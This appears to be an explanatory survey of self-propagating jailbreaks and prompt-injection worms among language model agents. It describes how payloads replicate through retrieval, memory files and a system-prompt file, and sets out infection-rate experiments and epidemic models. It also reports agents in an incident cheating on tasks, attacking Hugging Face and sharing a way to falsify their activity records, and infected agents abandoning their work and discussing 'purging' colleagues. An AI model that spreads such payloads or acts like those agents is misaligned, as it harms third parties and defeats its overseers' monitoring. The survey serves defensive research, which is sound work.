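# Training language model agents to resist self-propagating jailbreaks

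## What is a self-propagating jailbreak, and where can immunity sit?

A self-propagating jailbreak is text or an image that makes a language model agent misbehave and pass the same content on to other agents. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent runs the model in a loop, where it reads a task, chooses a step, calls a tool such as a mail client or a command line, reads the result and chooses again. Agents also keep notes between sessions and send one another messages. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, treat each of these extra channels as a way for hostile instructions to enter. They also found that an agent's final reply can look harmless even when an earlier plan, note or tool call was unsafe.

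A model's context is everything it reads before its next step. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write a context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the agent), u is the user's message, and d is a set of data segments (retrieved documents, tool outputs, web pages, replies from other agents, and stored memories). The model should follow s and u and treat d as material to work on, but no mechanism enforces the split. As *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) explains, instructions and data share one context window, and the model resolves conflicts between them with learned heuristics.

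Model developers publish rankings of whom the model should obey. Damianakis and Psounis combined several vendors' documents into one ranking, which puts the developer's hard rules first, then the system prompt, with the user's message in the middle. Messages from sub-agents and automatically saved memories come last and have no authority. A self-propagating jailbreak travels through these last two channels, so a model that followed the ranking perfectly would rarely be infected by one.

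When a session ends, the software around the model clears the context window, and the agent starts the next session with only its persistent memory, which is the files or databases where it saved notes.

### Jailbreaks and injections

A jailbreak is input that makes a model break its own safety rules. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in data the agent reads, which it wrongly obeys. Many writers also include "direct" injection, where the user types instructions that override the system prompt, but the hidden kind is the one that matters for spread between agents. Damianakis and Psounis give examples of attacks that are one but not the other. Text that makes a translation tool output computer code is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks the application's rules but no safety rule. A role-play trick sent to a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak but not an injection,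 because there is no instruction to override.

The attacker usually differs too. In a jailbreak, the attacker is typically the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes. In an indirect injection, a third party plants the text and the user is the victim. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes the two as stages of one attack. Injection puts hostile text into the model's context, and a jailbreak then keeps the model from refusing to act on it. The attacker can skip the jailbreak if the text contains only routine requests.

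Mia and colleagues count an injection as a jailbreak only when it bypasses an explicit safety policy. Under this definition, a good part of the research on spreading prompts is not about jailbreaks, because an agent that forwards an odd but harmless message breaks no safety policy. Using "self-propagating jailbreak" for both kinds of injection is more convenient, but it hides a difference that matters for training, because teaching a model to refuse harmful requests does not teach it to ignore harmless-looking requests from the wrong source.

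### One infection cycle

A small office might use four agents. A mail assistant drafts replies for the sales manager, a coordinator hands out tasks, and two coding agents share a project. An outsider sends the sales manager an email containing a payload, the content that will pass from agent to agent. The mail assistant saves the email to its database along with all the others.

So far the assistant has done nothing wrong. Some researchers already count it as a host, but in the stricter sense an infected agent is one that acts on the payload and can transmit it. The assistant becomes infected in this sense two days later, when the manager asks for a draft on a related subject. It searches its database for similar messages, retrieves the planted email, and treats it as an instruction, so the draft contains a copy of the payload. The manager sends the draft to a customer, whose own assistant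 saves it. The manager's assistant also forwards a summary to the coordinator, which adopts the payload and includes it in its next messages to the coding agents. Each transmission from an infected agent to a new one is called a hop.

A message between agents should carry no authority, but the software that delivers it can give it some. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of ideas that spread among agents, used a test setup that by default delivered other agents' messages through the user prompt, which the model has good reason to obey.

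The office software clears every context overnight. If a coding agent kept no trace of the payload, its infection ends there. If it wrote the payload into its notes, it reads them in the morning and the cycle starts again. How well the payload then spreads depends heavily on which file holds it. The agents of Papadopoulos and colleagues had an ordinary memory file and a second file, SOUL.md, which the software pasted into the system prompt at every start. Agents that held the payload in SOUL.md infected their next contact in 55% of attempts. Agents that held it only in other files did so in 17%, and in 68% of their attempts the carrier caused the failure, for instance by never mentioning the payload. A context reset is therefore an obstacle, but an editable system prompt largely removes it, because text that came in with no authority now ranks near the top.

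### Morris II

According to Brodt and colleagues, the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with attacks on databases. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) gave an early demonstration that an injection could travel by itself. It presented a self-replicating email for AI mail assistants, named Morris II after the Morris worm that spread across the internet in 1988.

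Their assistants used retrieval-augmented generation: before writing, the assistant searches a database for relevant documents and adds them to the context. The email contained a jailbreak, an order to copy the text into the output, and a malicious task, in this case collecting private details from other emails. Write w for that whole text and G for the model. The prompt replicates itself if

G(a ∥ w ∥ b) → a′ ∥ w ∥ p ∥ b′

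where ∥ joins pieces of text, the a's and b's are harmless surroundings and p is the product of the malicious task. Since w comes out as it went in, the output can serve as the next input.

Cohen and colleagues tested this on the mailboxes of 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails researchers use as a public dataset. Each mailbox held 100 real emails and the planted one, and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote 3,000 drafts. In a separate test in which the search returned 70% of the mailbox, it found the planted email 77.1% of the time with one opening paragraph and 19.5% with another. With 20 emails in the context, multiplying the rates for retrieval, exact copying and data theft gave about 20%, both for replies and for drafts that the assistant expanded. From this they expect one new infected client for every five emails, an extrapolation that assumes that users send the drafts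 unedited and recipients run the same sort of assistant.

They also measured how well the text survives repeated copying. They put the draft from one employee's assistant into the context of the next employee's assistant, for 20 hops, in 50 random orders. The rate at which copying and data theft both succeeded stayed above 90% up to the 11th hop, then fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on the size of the context. In a comparison of models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had dropped to 64% by the 20th hop. In all of these runs, the experimenters put the planted email into the context themselves, so the 90% figure, which comes from 2024 models, measures copying after retrieval and does not show how an outbreak would spread.

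An earlier version of *Here Comes The AI Worm* also describes an attack that hid the prompt in an image attachment. The first text attack ran against GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, according to Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (2024). The researchers ran all of these attacks in a laboratory, on a mail client they wrote for the purpose, and anyone who read the draft before sending it could see the copied text.

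### Three ways of copying

In some systems, a retrieval database copies the jailbreak by storing an incoming item and returning it unchanged, regardless of how the model interprets it. Agent Smith, an attack by Gu and colleagues on agents that retrieve images, works largely this way. In other systems, the payload includes an instruction to reproduce it. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes an attack in which each agent must include the whole prompt in its output to the next. An agent can also adopt an idea and restate it in its own words, which is the case that interests Papadopoulos and colleagues. They classify the earlier retrieval-based attacks as copying by the architecture. That is only partly right for Morris II, because the model had to obey the copying instruction before the next database could store the result.

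Agents change the message as they retell it. In one of the chains that Papadopoulos and colleagues ran, the payload began as a plea for the rights of AI systems. By the late hops, it no longer mentioned rights and was only an invitation to join a "chain of minds". The share of newly infected agents did not fall as the original content faded. When the researchers used a language model to propose variations and selected for payloads that kept their content, the search often produced payloads that demanded exact copying. An attacker who wants a particular harmful action after ten hops also has an incentive to demand exact copying.

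Exact copies are easy to recognise. Cohen and colleagues built a filter, the Virtual Donkey, that compares each draft with the emails the model had just read. It scores their overlap in wording with three standard measures and passes the highest scores to a small classifier. It caught every replicating draft in the test set and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. It also worked on jailbreak wordings it had not met in training. It did less well on a different collection, emails from Hillary Clinton's time as Secretary of State, scoring between 0.79 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Cohen and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knows about the filter. The obvious attack is to have each agent paraphrase the jailbreak, and a filter that looks for shared wording would probably miss much of that.

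A model trained to ignore instructions in its data will not carry out an order to copy the payload, however the attacker words it. But the training does not remove the email from the database, and an assistant that ignores the payload may still quote the thread that contains it, so it can expose others without being infected itself. Persuasion is also hard to train against, because there may be no planted command to ignore, only another agent promoting an idea, and agents that work together have to accept one another's suggestions most of the time.

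### The other "AI worms"

Press reports, such as IT Brew's *AI worms demonstrate new kind of cyberattack* (2024), called Morris II an AI worm. The term now also covers malware that uses a language model to break into computers. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built one in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) and released it on an isolated network of 33 machines. The worm looks for ordinary security holes, plans an attack on each machine it finds and installs a copy of itself. If the machine has a suitable graphics processor, the worm also installs an openly available language model. Over 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to 20.4 machines on average.

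In that case, the attack spreads as a program, sometimes with a model's weights, and the victims need not run any AI. Training the office's agents to ignore injected instructions would not help, because the attacker controls the model inside the worm. The relevant defences are patching and network isolation. Some attacks are hybrids. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried a payload that got an agent to run a script, which then rewrote the agent's standing instructions. Resistance in the model can stop the agent from running the script, but it can't stop the script from rewriting those instructions once it runs.

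### Where immunity can sit

Immunity can sit in the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. Fine-tuning adjusts these weights by training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. If the examples contain planted instructions and the correct answers ignore them, the model should learn to ignore such instructions in new contexts too.

Resistance trained into the weights survives every context reset, and no payload can delete it by editing a file. Every agent that runs the model has it, so an attack that defeats it in one agent will probably defeat it in all of them. Training it requires access to the weights. Lee and Tiwari point out that this limits such defences to open models, while defences written into the prompt also work on models that a company offers only as a service.

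The second place immunity can sit is in an agent's context and memory. An operator can add a warning to the system prompt, or a memory vaccine, which is an invented memory of having safely handled a malicious message. Both are easy to add and take effect immediately. But they are stored in the same space that the payload is designed to write to, so an agent that can edit its own standing instructions can in principle lose its protection.

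The last place immunity can sit is the population. It depends on which agents carry a protection, which agents can reach which others, and whether a cure sample, a harmless item that displaces the payload, can travel the same routes as the payload. Cleaning agents one at a time may not be enough, because a cleaned agent can catch the payload again from a neighbour. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that operators would likely have to reset most infected agents at once, but they did not test this. A population can also be safe while every agent in it is still susceptible, because an outbreak dies out if each infected agent infects fewer than one other on average.

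## How far do these prompts spread when nothing stops them?

In simulations, these prompts have spread to nearly every agent in a network in some cases and to none beyond the first in others. The result depends on how the agents meet, what they remember and which model they run. Researchers also count different things as an infection, so their percentages are rarely directly comparable.

### Two experiments from 2024

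In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million agents, all running LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads both images and text. Each agent had its own personality, a record of recent chats and a small album of images. Each round paired the agents at random, one as questioner and the other as answerer. The questioner retrieved an image from its album, asked a question about it and sent both to the answerer, which replied and saved the image in its own album. The researchers put one manipulated image into one agent's album and did not intervene again.

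An agent counted as infected if it carried the image and behaved harmfully, asking harmful questions in one role and giving harmful answers in the other. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all of the million agents were infected. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, so a larger population gives little protection. Gu and colleagues calculate that infecting a billion agents would take about 14 more rounds than infecting a million, if every exposure succeeds and no agent recovers.

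This set-up favored the attacker. All the agents ran the same model, so an image that worked on one would probably work on the rest. Every agent also had to talk to a random partner each round, and every questioner had to send an image. Gu and colleagues call the random pairing a proof of concept.

Lee and Tiwari used text and much smaller groups. In their teams, one agent read an email, PDF or web page that contained the payload, and a line of other agents, such as a summariser and an editor, worked on the result. For most attacks, success meant that the last agent gave the user the malicious output without revealing the payload. Data theft was harder because it required compromising at least three agents: one that read the document, one that fetched the records and one that wrote code to send them out.

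In some runs the agents shared their complete message history, so every agent could read the payload even if its neighbour had not copied it. In others, each agent saw only part of the history, from the agents before it. The success rate was about 20% lower in these runs, because a single agent that failed to copy the payload broke the chain. Lee and Tiwari also tried a version of the attack with no copying instruction. It struggled to spread past two agents when histories were partial. With shared histories, it was better at stealing data than the self-copying version in teams of more than three agents, by 8.48% on average, probably because copying was an extra step that each agent could get wrong. Self-replication is therefore most useful to an attacker when the agents see little of one another's messages.

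In tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted more of the attacks than the newer GPT-4o, largely because it was less able to carry them out. When self-copying attacks failed, GPT-4o had ignored the payload in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 9%. GPT-3.5 more often did nothing, produced an error or garbled the copy. A low infection rate can therefore mean that a model is too weak to spread the payload, and this protection will disappear as the model improves.

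Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. They started each outbreak by overwriting one agent's system prompt. Everyone in the town of 10 was infected by turn 4.7 on average, and doubling the population added only 1.6 turns. They do not define when an agent counts as infected. The spread depended on the memory system. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model had rated them, and the payload contained text that pushed its own rating to 10 out of 10. Without that text, GPT-4o rated the payload 1.94 on average, agents recalled other memories instead, and the outbreak died out within three turns.

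### A team of six coding agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested newer models in a setting closer to how companies use agents. Six agents shared a coding project and could send one another private messages. Five were ordinary workers that took tasks from a common queue. The sixth had a system prompt that gave it an ideology to spread, and its only tool was messaging. Each agent ran for 30 turns.

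The payloads were the ones that spread best in an automated search like the one mentioned earlier, so an attacker's first attempt would probably spread less well. Two of the ideologies, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were harmless. The others were the global dominance of one country and "AI supremacy", the researchers' term for the dominance of AI systems over humans.

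Papadopoulos and colleagues judged whether each worker was infected from MEMORY.md, the worker's private notes file. At the end of a run, the software warned the workers that it was about to wipe their contexts and gave them one last turn to write down what was important to them. A language model then scored each file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, given for notes that clearly advocated the ideology, counted as an infection. The researchers had also tried judging the full transcripts and questioning the agents afterwards, but found the results noisy.

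This test is strict because an agent that chatted about whales and then went back to work would not count. It can also miss problems. DeepSeek V3.2 appeared unaffected in the AI welfare runs because it never wrote to its memory, which the researchers attributed mainly to a lack of ability.

The harmless ideologies spread in almost every model. AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be better at resisting harmful payloads, but these models differ in many other ways too. The researchers developed the harmful payloads on Gemini 3 Flash after every attempt to develop them on Haiku had failed. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 faced only these payloads, which were tuned to another company's model, so their resistance was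 tested less directly than Haiku's.

In the Gemini teams, infected agents abandoned their assigned work and often discussed converting or "purging" colleagues who had not joined. Agents infected later in the run did this among themselves, without the original carrier. Seriously harmful actions were rare, but in one of 20 trials, an agent sent a command to an internal service of the cloud platform it ran on.

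All of these results come from teams in which the original carrier could message everybody. In a second arrangement, the carrier could message only one worker, which could message the rest. Adoption was low because the payload usually failed to spread from that worker to the others. The search had scored payloads in the fully connected team, where the original carrier did much of the persuading, so a payload could score well even if the agents it converted persuaded nobody. High infection rates in the connected team therefore mostly show that one persistent agent can persuade five colleagues, and are weak evidence that those colleagues would infect anyone else.

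### Chains with a memory wipe at every hop

Papadopoulos and colleagues measured how a payload spreads along a chain of agents. An infected agent and a clean one, each on its own machine, could exchange messages for ten turns each. The software then wiped their contexts and left only their files. A language model checked whether the clean agent's files now held both the payload's content and instructions likely to make the agent spread it. If so, the agent counted as infected and met new clean agents at the next hop in the chain. The researchers fixed the number of meetings per hop, so the share of clean agents that became infected estimates the chance that one meeting passes on the payload.

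Besides ideologies, Papadopoulos and colleagues tested four payloads that told the agent to advertise a cryptocurrency in a text file, secretly mark the files it saved to a code repository, delete the user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. The search found a version of each that spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5. It found no payload for stealing secrets that spread on Haiku. They compare this work with ClawWorm, a 2026 attack by Zhang and colleagues on agents that run in OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework. ClawWorm spread through conversations in messaging apps and through malicious add-ons that agents installed.

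The infection rate for the action payloads dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly level. The researchers also recorded why meetings failed for carriers with the payload in SOUL.md (the file that feeds the system prompt) and for carriers without it there.

| Carrier | Share of later attempts | Payload passed on | Carrier at fault | Target at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original carrier | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
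| Later carrier, payload in SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later carrier, payload only in other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Overall, later carriers succeeded in about 50% of their meetings, down from 61%. The rate fell because later carriers quite often never made a proper attempt, not because targets were warier. Excluding meetings in which the carrier was at fault, the original carrier succeeded 62% of the time and later carriers with the payload in SOUL.md succeeded 71% of the time. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to the payload merging with the text already in SOUL.md. A test that only shows a payload to a clean agent and records whether it gives in would miss these failures by the carrier.

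The 50% figure also applies only to payloads that the search selected. The researchers accepted a payload only if it survived a five-hop chain, usually with 20 meetings at each hop. The error bars on the rates treat the previous hop's result as fixed, so repeated outbreaks would vary more than the bars suggest.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the payload. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers wrote the payload into an agent's own SOUL.md, the agent deleted it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its SOUL.md was otherwise empty. GPT-5.4 had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, but it was about as susceptible to the action payloads as Claude Haiku 4.5. Similarly, no harmful ideology spread in the Haiku chains, but the payload that deleted files did, because its text made the deletion look helpful.

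Harmless payloads spread better than harmful ones mainly when the model can recognise the harm. An attacker who disguises the harm gets some of the advantage of a harmless payload. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted more broadly, since they treated self-replication itself as a reason to refuse, whatever the payload's purpose. This is closer to what training against self-propagating jailbreaks would have to achieve.

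With the installation script, some agents adopted the payload but did not carry out the action as specified, because they inspected the script before running it. These agents did less damage on their own machines, but they could still expose other agents.

The spread also depended on the agents' circumstances. Those with an empty SOUL.md and nothing to do were the easiest to infect. Agents with coding tasks spread the payload less, mainly because carriers focused on their project files and didn't mention it. Telling agents that they were on a social network gave them substantial protection because they trusted the messages less, while giving them a personality did not protect them. A short warning in the system prompt had the largest effect, stopping the action payloads altogether in these tests.

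### Drift over ten and twenty hops

For the ideologies, the researchers measured separately whether the payload was still spreading and whether its original content survived. At each hop, they let the infected agents look through their files and then asked them questions designed to bring out the ideology. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 2.

Of the payloads moved from the coding team into the chain, AI supremacy and German dominance did not infect even the first agent. The whale payload lasted only a few hops. AI welfare, American dominance and Chinese dominance survived all ten, but the agents' answers contained little of the ideology, and less as the chain went on. In these runs, an agent counted as infected if its files were likely to make it pass something on, regardless of content, so the infection rate overstates how well the ideologies spread.

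Part of the drift came from retelling, which often made the message more acceptable to the agents. The rest came from the default SOUL.md, which tells the agent to be helpful. Many agents were reluctant to overwrite this file, so the ideology got mixed with its instructions. In one chain, a payload about American dominance turned into a protocol about the operating system the agents were running on. In another, a payload about AI supremacy had become, by the late hops, a policy of keeping things in order until humans decided what they wanted done.

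Payloads developed in the chain itself did better, and some kept their ideology mostly intact for ten hops. The search used two-hop chains, and many other payloads that scored well at that length lost their ideology over longer chains. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect worse drift in a more varied population.

The action payloads contained instructions to copy them exactly, and they lasted longer. All four were still spreading at the end of 20-hop runs. The researchers compared the surviving texts with the originals by counting shared six-word sequences. Two payloads kept accumulating changes. The other two also produced variants, but these soon died out, and most surviving copies were identical to the original.

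The researchers then tried some of the variants from the last hop on 50 clean agents each. Some infected more agents than the original had. The chain had selected for variants that spread, because only those reached the next hop. The test was artificial in that the researchers deleted every file except SOUL.md between hops, and a single meeting is weak evidence of how a variant would do over another 20. The result is still a problem for anyone training a model on known payloads, because a payload's wording and infection rate may both have changed by the time an agent meets it.

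### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, connected tens of thousands of them at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of it and tried to get their action payloads to spread through posts. A clean agent browsed a feed with the payload in the latest post. If the agent became infected, the software wiped its context, moved the clock forward two hours and let it post again. Its new post became the payload for the next agent.

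Some posts infected an agent, but extensive searching on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 found no payload that infected an agent at the second hop, even when the action was harmless and SOUL.md was empty. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages. They also read many unrelated posts, and an infected agent's own post mixed the payload with other things it had read.

The hybrid payload, in which a script rewrites the agent's standing instructions, avoids this dilution. It spread across one hop about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% with GPT-5.4, and it did not work on Haiku. The researchers did not test it over several hops.

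They also searched 1.4 million posts from the real Moltbook, dated up to 18 March 2026. Removing one large spam campaign halved that number. A keyword filter left about 35,000 candidates, and a language model classified about 2,000 of these, by roughly 400 authors, as attempts to spread something like a self-propagating idea. The researchers then looked for other posts with the same links, unusual words or ten-word sequences as these, or with a similar general meaning.

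Nearly every group of posts that first looked like an outbreak came mostly from one account or a handful of accounts. The clearest example was an invitation to post in a particular forum and to attach the same invitation to all future posts. Seven accounts that posted in sync, and probably belonged to one person, produced most of the traffic. A few other agents followed the instruction, but the forum went quiet soon after the seven accounts stopped. The researchers found no sign that any account that picked up the instruction from a repost had passed it on.

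One partial exception was a mock religion called Crustafarianism. Posts about it continued briefly after its main promoter slowed down, but it was also popular with people, so human owners may have been prompting some of the agents. The command to install it overwrote the agent's SOUL.md, but fewer than ten posts containing the command came from agents other than the promoter.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that there was probably no successful outbreak on Moltbook, but call their analysis rough. Their keyword filter would miss a payload that contained no explicit request to be copied, and public posts do not show what agents wrote in their files. The search is therefore better evidence against a large, obvious outbreak than against a small or slow one.

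### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks, and while looking for ways to cheat, these agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software repository. Roughly 1,200 agents took part in the resulting message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers seem to have hoped mainly to learn how the test was scored.

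METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined messages and transcripts at OpenAI over six days. It counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought the board's research into cheating would be broadly useful, and they were inclined to help their peers.

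This looks like contagion, which Anderson (2026) proposes as one explanation in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation. He points to an agent that justified continuing the attack by noting that its peers were doing it. But he says the strength of the effect is not yet clear. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have needed little persuasion. Anderson also describes another mechanism, in which a feature of a shared environment triggers the same misbehaviour in many agents at once, with no transmission between them. He reports that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under the direction of other agents was an important reason they deferred to the group.

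METR's evidence cannot show the effect of exposure to the board, because its analysis covered only agents that had used it. METR would need to compare them with agents that were stuck on similar tasks and never found the board. Even then, the effect would be difficult to interpret, because the board gave agents means as well as motives. For example, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them on the board for the others. Anderson notes that OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models with weakened refusals for hacking requests. For these reasons, and because nobody had planted a payload, the 90% figure is not an infection rate.

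Spread is easier to see in a narrower case, where a specific method passed between agents. Agents on the board developed a way to falsify parts of their own activity records and shared it, and it appeared in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. But agents adopted it because it was useful to them, which is a different problem from an agent obeying an instruction planted in its data.

### From test networks to deployed ones

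The chain experiments show that a payload can survive complete loss of context and keep infecting agents that run some current models, but they do not measure the infection rate in ordinary use. The agents started with almost nothing in their workspace, a partner already connected, and ten turns to talk. They could also rewrite part of their own system prompt, which many deployed agents cannot do. These conditions probably raised the infection rate.

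Other choices may have lowered the measured spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues relied on a language model to write the payloads in their search but did not give it known jailbreaks, which might have broken the more resistant models. They also did not study agents with long working histories or follow an infected agent over weeks. Sonnet 4.6's immunity and the failure on the imitation of Moltbook were therefore observed against only one method of attack.

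An attacker might not need self-replication at all. In the six-agent team, the agents shared one environment, so taking over one agent could give access to the underlying machine. On an open social network, flooding the site with automated posts may be easier. Papadopoulos and colleagues think the threat is more serious inside a company, where outsiders can reach only a few agents and the agents with valuable permissions are several hops further in. This resembles their second coding team, in which payloads usually failed at the second hop. An attacker who developed payloads for such a network would presumably do better, as the payloads developed in the chain did.

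The researchers set how often agents met in all of these simulations. Gu and colleagues gave every agent one chat per round, Lee and Tiwari paired the townspeople each turn, and Papadopoulos and colleagues fixed the number of meetings at each hop. In a deployed network, the number of contacts depends on the agents' work and on how soon someone notices the infection. A payload that spreads in half of the meetings between carriers and clean agents will die out if each carrier meets only one clean agent before someone cleans it.

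## What decides whether an outbreak grows or dies out?

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that one infected agent causes. An outbreak can keep growing only while R is above 1.

With no defence in place, its value is

R0 = d × q

Here q, the susceptibility, is the probability that one exposure infects a clean agent. The fan-out, d, is the average number of exposures an infected agent causes before it recovers or someone stops it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying et al., 2026), from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, gives the fan-out as d = λ/γ, where λ is the rate at which an infected agent exposes others and γ is its recovery rate. An agent that sends two infectious messages an hour and stays infected for five hours has a fan-out of 10. Halving the message rate, the duration or the susceptibility has the same effect on R0.

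### Below and above the threshold

One infected agent causes R new infections on average, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the total, including the first agent, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

This gives 2 infected agents at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. The total doesn't depend on the size of the network, as long as the network is much larger than the outbreak. *Flow Subgraphs and Flow Network Design under End-to-End Power Dissipation Constraints* (2026) applies the same result to the side branches of random networks, where the probability of a branch also falls exponentially with its size. Getting R just below 1 is a poor target for a defence, because lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9 prevents nine-tenths of the infections.

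If R is above 1, an outbreak can still die out by luck, because the first few carriers may infect nobody. The odds depend on how evenly infections are distributed among carriers. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured this in simulated networks of 30 assistants. Each assistant worked for a different user and could not message the others, but the users exchanged documents that their assistants read and wrote. The payload travelled in these documents, and an outside server restored its original wording. An assistant counted as infected when it saved the attacker's goal to memory or wrote an infected document.

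Across four models, assistants infected in the first 15 time steps infected an average of 1.66 others (R = 1.66). But 53% of all infected assistants infected nobody, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. If all infected assistants were equally infectious, an outbreak starting from one assistant would die out about a third of the time. With the variation in infectiousness fitted in the study, this rises to about 64%. Both figures are calculations, and the second relies on a small sample. An attacker can also try again, and at 64% per attempt, the chance that five separate introductions all die out is about 11%.

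The results for each model show that susceptibility alone does not determine R. The study measured the chance of infection per infected document in smaller networks of 3 to 12 assistants.

| Model | Infected after reading an infected document | R, steps 0–15 | R, steps 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 1.57 | 0.57 |
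| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 1.59 | 0.68 |

The early values come from only 19 to 30 infected assistants per model, and a single assistant that infected 19 others raised the Kimi figure. DeepSeek adopted the payload almost every time it read the payload, so its R of 1.59 implies that each carrier exposed only about 1.6 clean assistants. In such a network, cutting q below about 0.6 would be enough to stop an outbreak, but with a fan-out of 10, q would have to fall below 0.1.

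Cleaning an infected assistant may not end the exposures it causes. In one DeepSeek run, a single document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, long after its author had finished with it. So the fan-out has to include exposures from whatever a carrier leaves behind.

### Agent Smith's equation

In the simulation by Gu and colleagues, agents chatted in random pairs, so one equation can describe the spread. Let c be the share of agents that carry the malicious image. A carrier that asks the questions passes the image to a clean partner with probability β, and any carrier loses it with probability γ per round. The chance that a pair consists of an infected questioner and a clean answerer is c(1 − c), and there is one pair for every two agents, so

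dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

If β > 2γ and the initial share is c0, the solution is

c(t) = c0(β − 2γ) / [(β − 2γ − c0β)e^(−(β − 2γ)t/2) + c0β]

If β > 2γ, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, whatever the starting point. If β ≤ 2γ, it falls to zero. This is the same threshold as before, R0 = 1, because a carrier keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average and asks the questions in half of them, so its fan-out is 1/(2γ) and R0 = β/(2γ). Above the threshold, the long-run share is therefore 1 − 1/R0.

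While few agents carry the image, 1 − c is close to 1 and the share grows in proportion to e^((β − 2γ)t/2). An outbreak that starts with one agent in N has to grow almost N-fold, which takes about

(2/(β − 2γ)) × ln N

rounds, plus a term that hardly depends on N. With β = 1 and γ = 0, a thousandfold increase takes 2 ln 1,000 rounds, which is the source of the 14 extra rounds for a billion agents instead of a million. The same arithmetic affects the headline result. To save computation, Gu and colleagues started the million-agent run with the image in 1,024 albums, not one. By their own formula, starting from one album would have added at least another 14 rounds to the 27 to 31 they reported.

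In this system, an agent recovers when newer images push the malicious one out of its album, so a smaller album means faster recovery. In one test with 256 agents, reducing the album from ten images to two cut the share of agents behaving harmfully after 16 rounds from 85% to 44%. The share still passed 90% by about round 24, so faster recovery slowed the outbreak but did not bring it below the threshold for growth.

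The exponential growth also depends on every agent meeting a new random partner each round. In the document networks of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, infections grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps, because they could spread only when users exchanged files.

*AgentWorm* (2026) applies a similar model to an attack that spreads through agents' messages and configuration files. It assumes that every agent is in contact with five others per cycle and multiplies this by measured attack success rates of 40% for Kimi-K2.5 and 84% for Minimax-M2.5. The paper calls the results, 2.0 and 4.2, R0, but they count new infections in a single cycle. The paper's other formula covers the whole time an agent stays infected, and gives 21 to 32 when operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. If they cleaned half, it would give about 1.6 to 2.4, still enough for the infection to persist.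 All these figures are projections from attack success rates, not observed outbreaks, and they are comparable with reproduction numbers in other papers only if they cover the same period.

### Networks with several models

A single q cannot describe a network in which some agents run a weak model and others a strong one. Wu and colleagues handle this with a next-generation matrix, a standard tool in epidemiology. Their unit is one agent session, which can be susceptible, exposed (it has received the harmful material but has not acted on it), infected or recovered. Recovery gives no lasting immunity. The entry in row b and column a of the matrix is

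K_ba = (λ_a→b / γ_a) × E[q_a→b]

This is the average number of sessions running model b that one infected session running model a will infect. The infected session passes material to sessions of model b at rate λ_a→b and recovers at rate γ_a, which includes both self-correction and operator resets. The last factor is the probability that the receiving session adopts the harmful behaviour, averaged over the forms the material might take, such as a fragment of a plan or a complete action waiting to run.

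R0, the spectral radius of K, is the factor by which infections multiply each generation once the mix of infected models has settled. With only one model, R0 reduces to d × q. When R0 is below 1, the matrix (I − K)⁻¹ replaces 1/(1 − R) in the formula for outbreak size.

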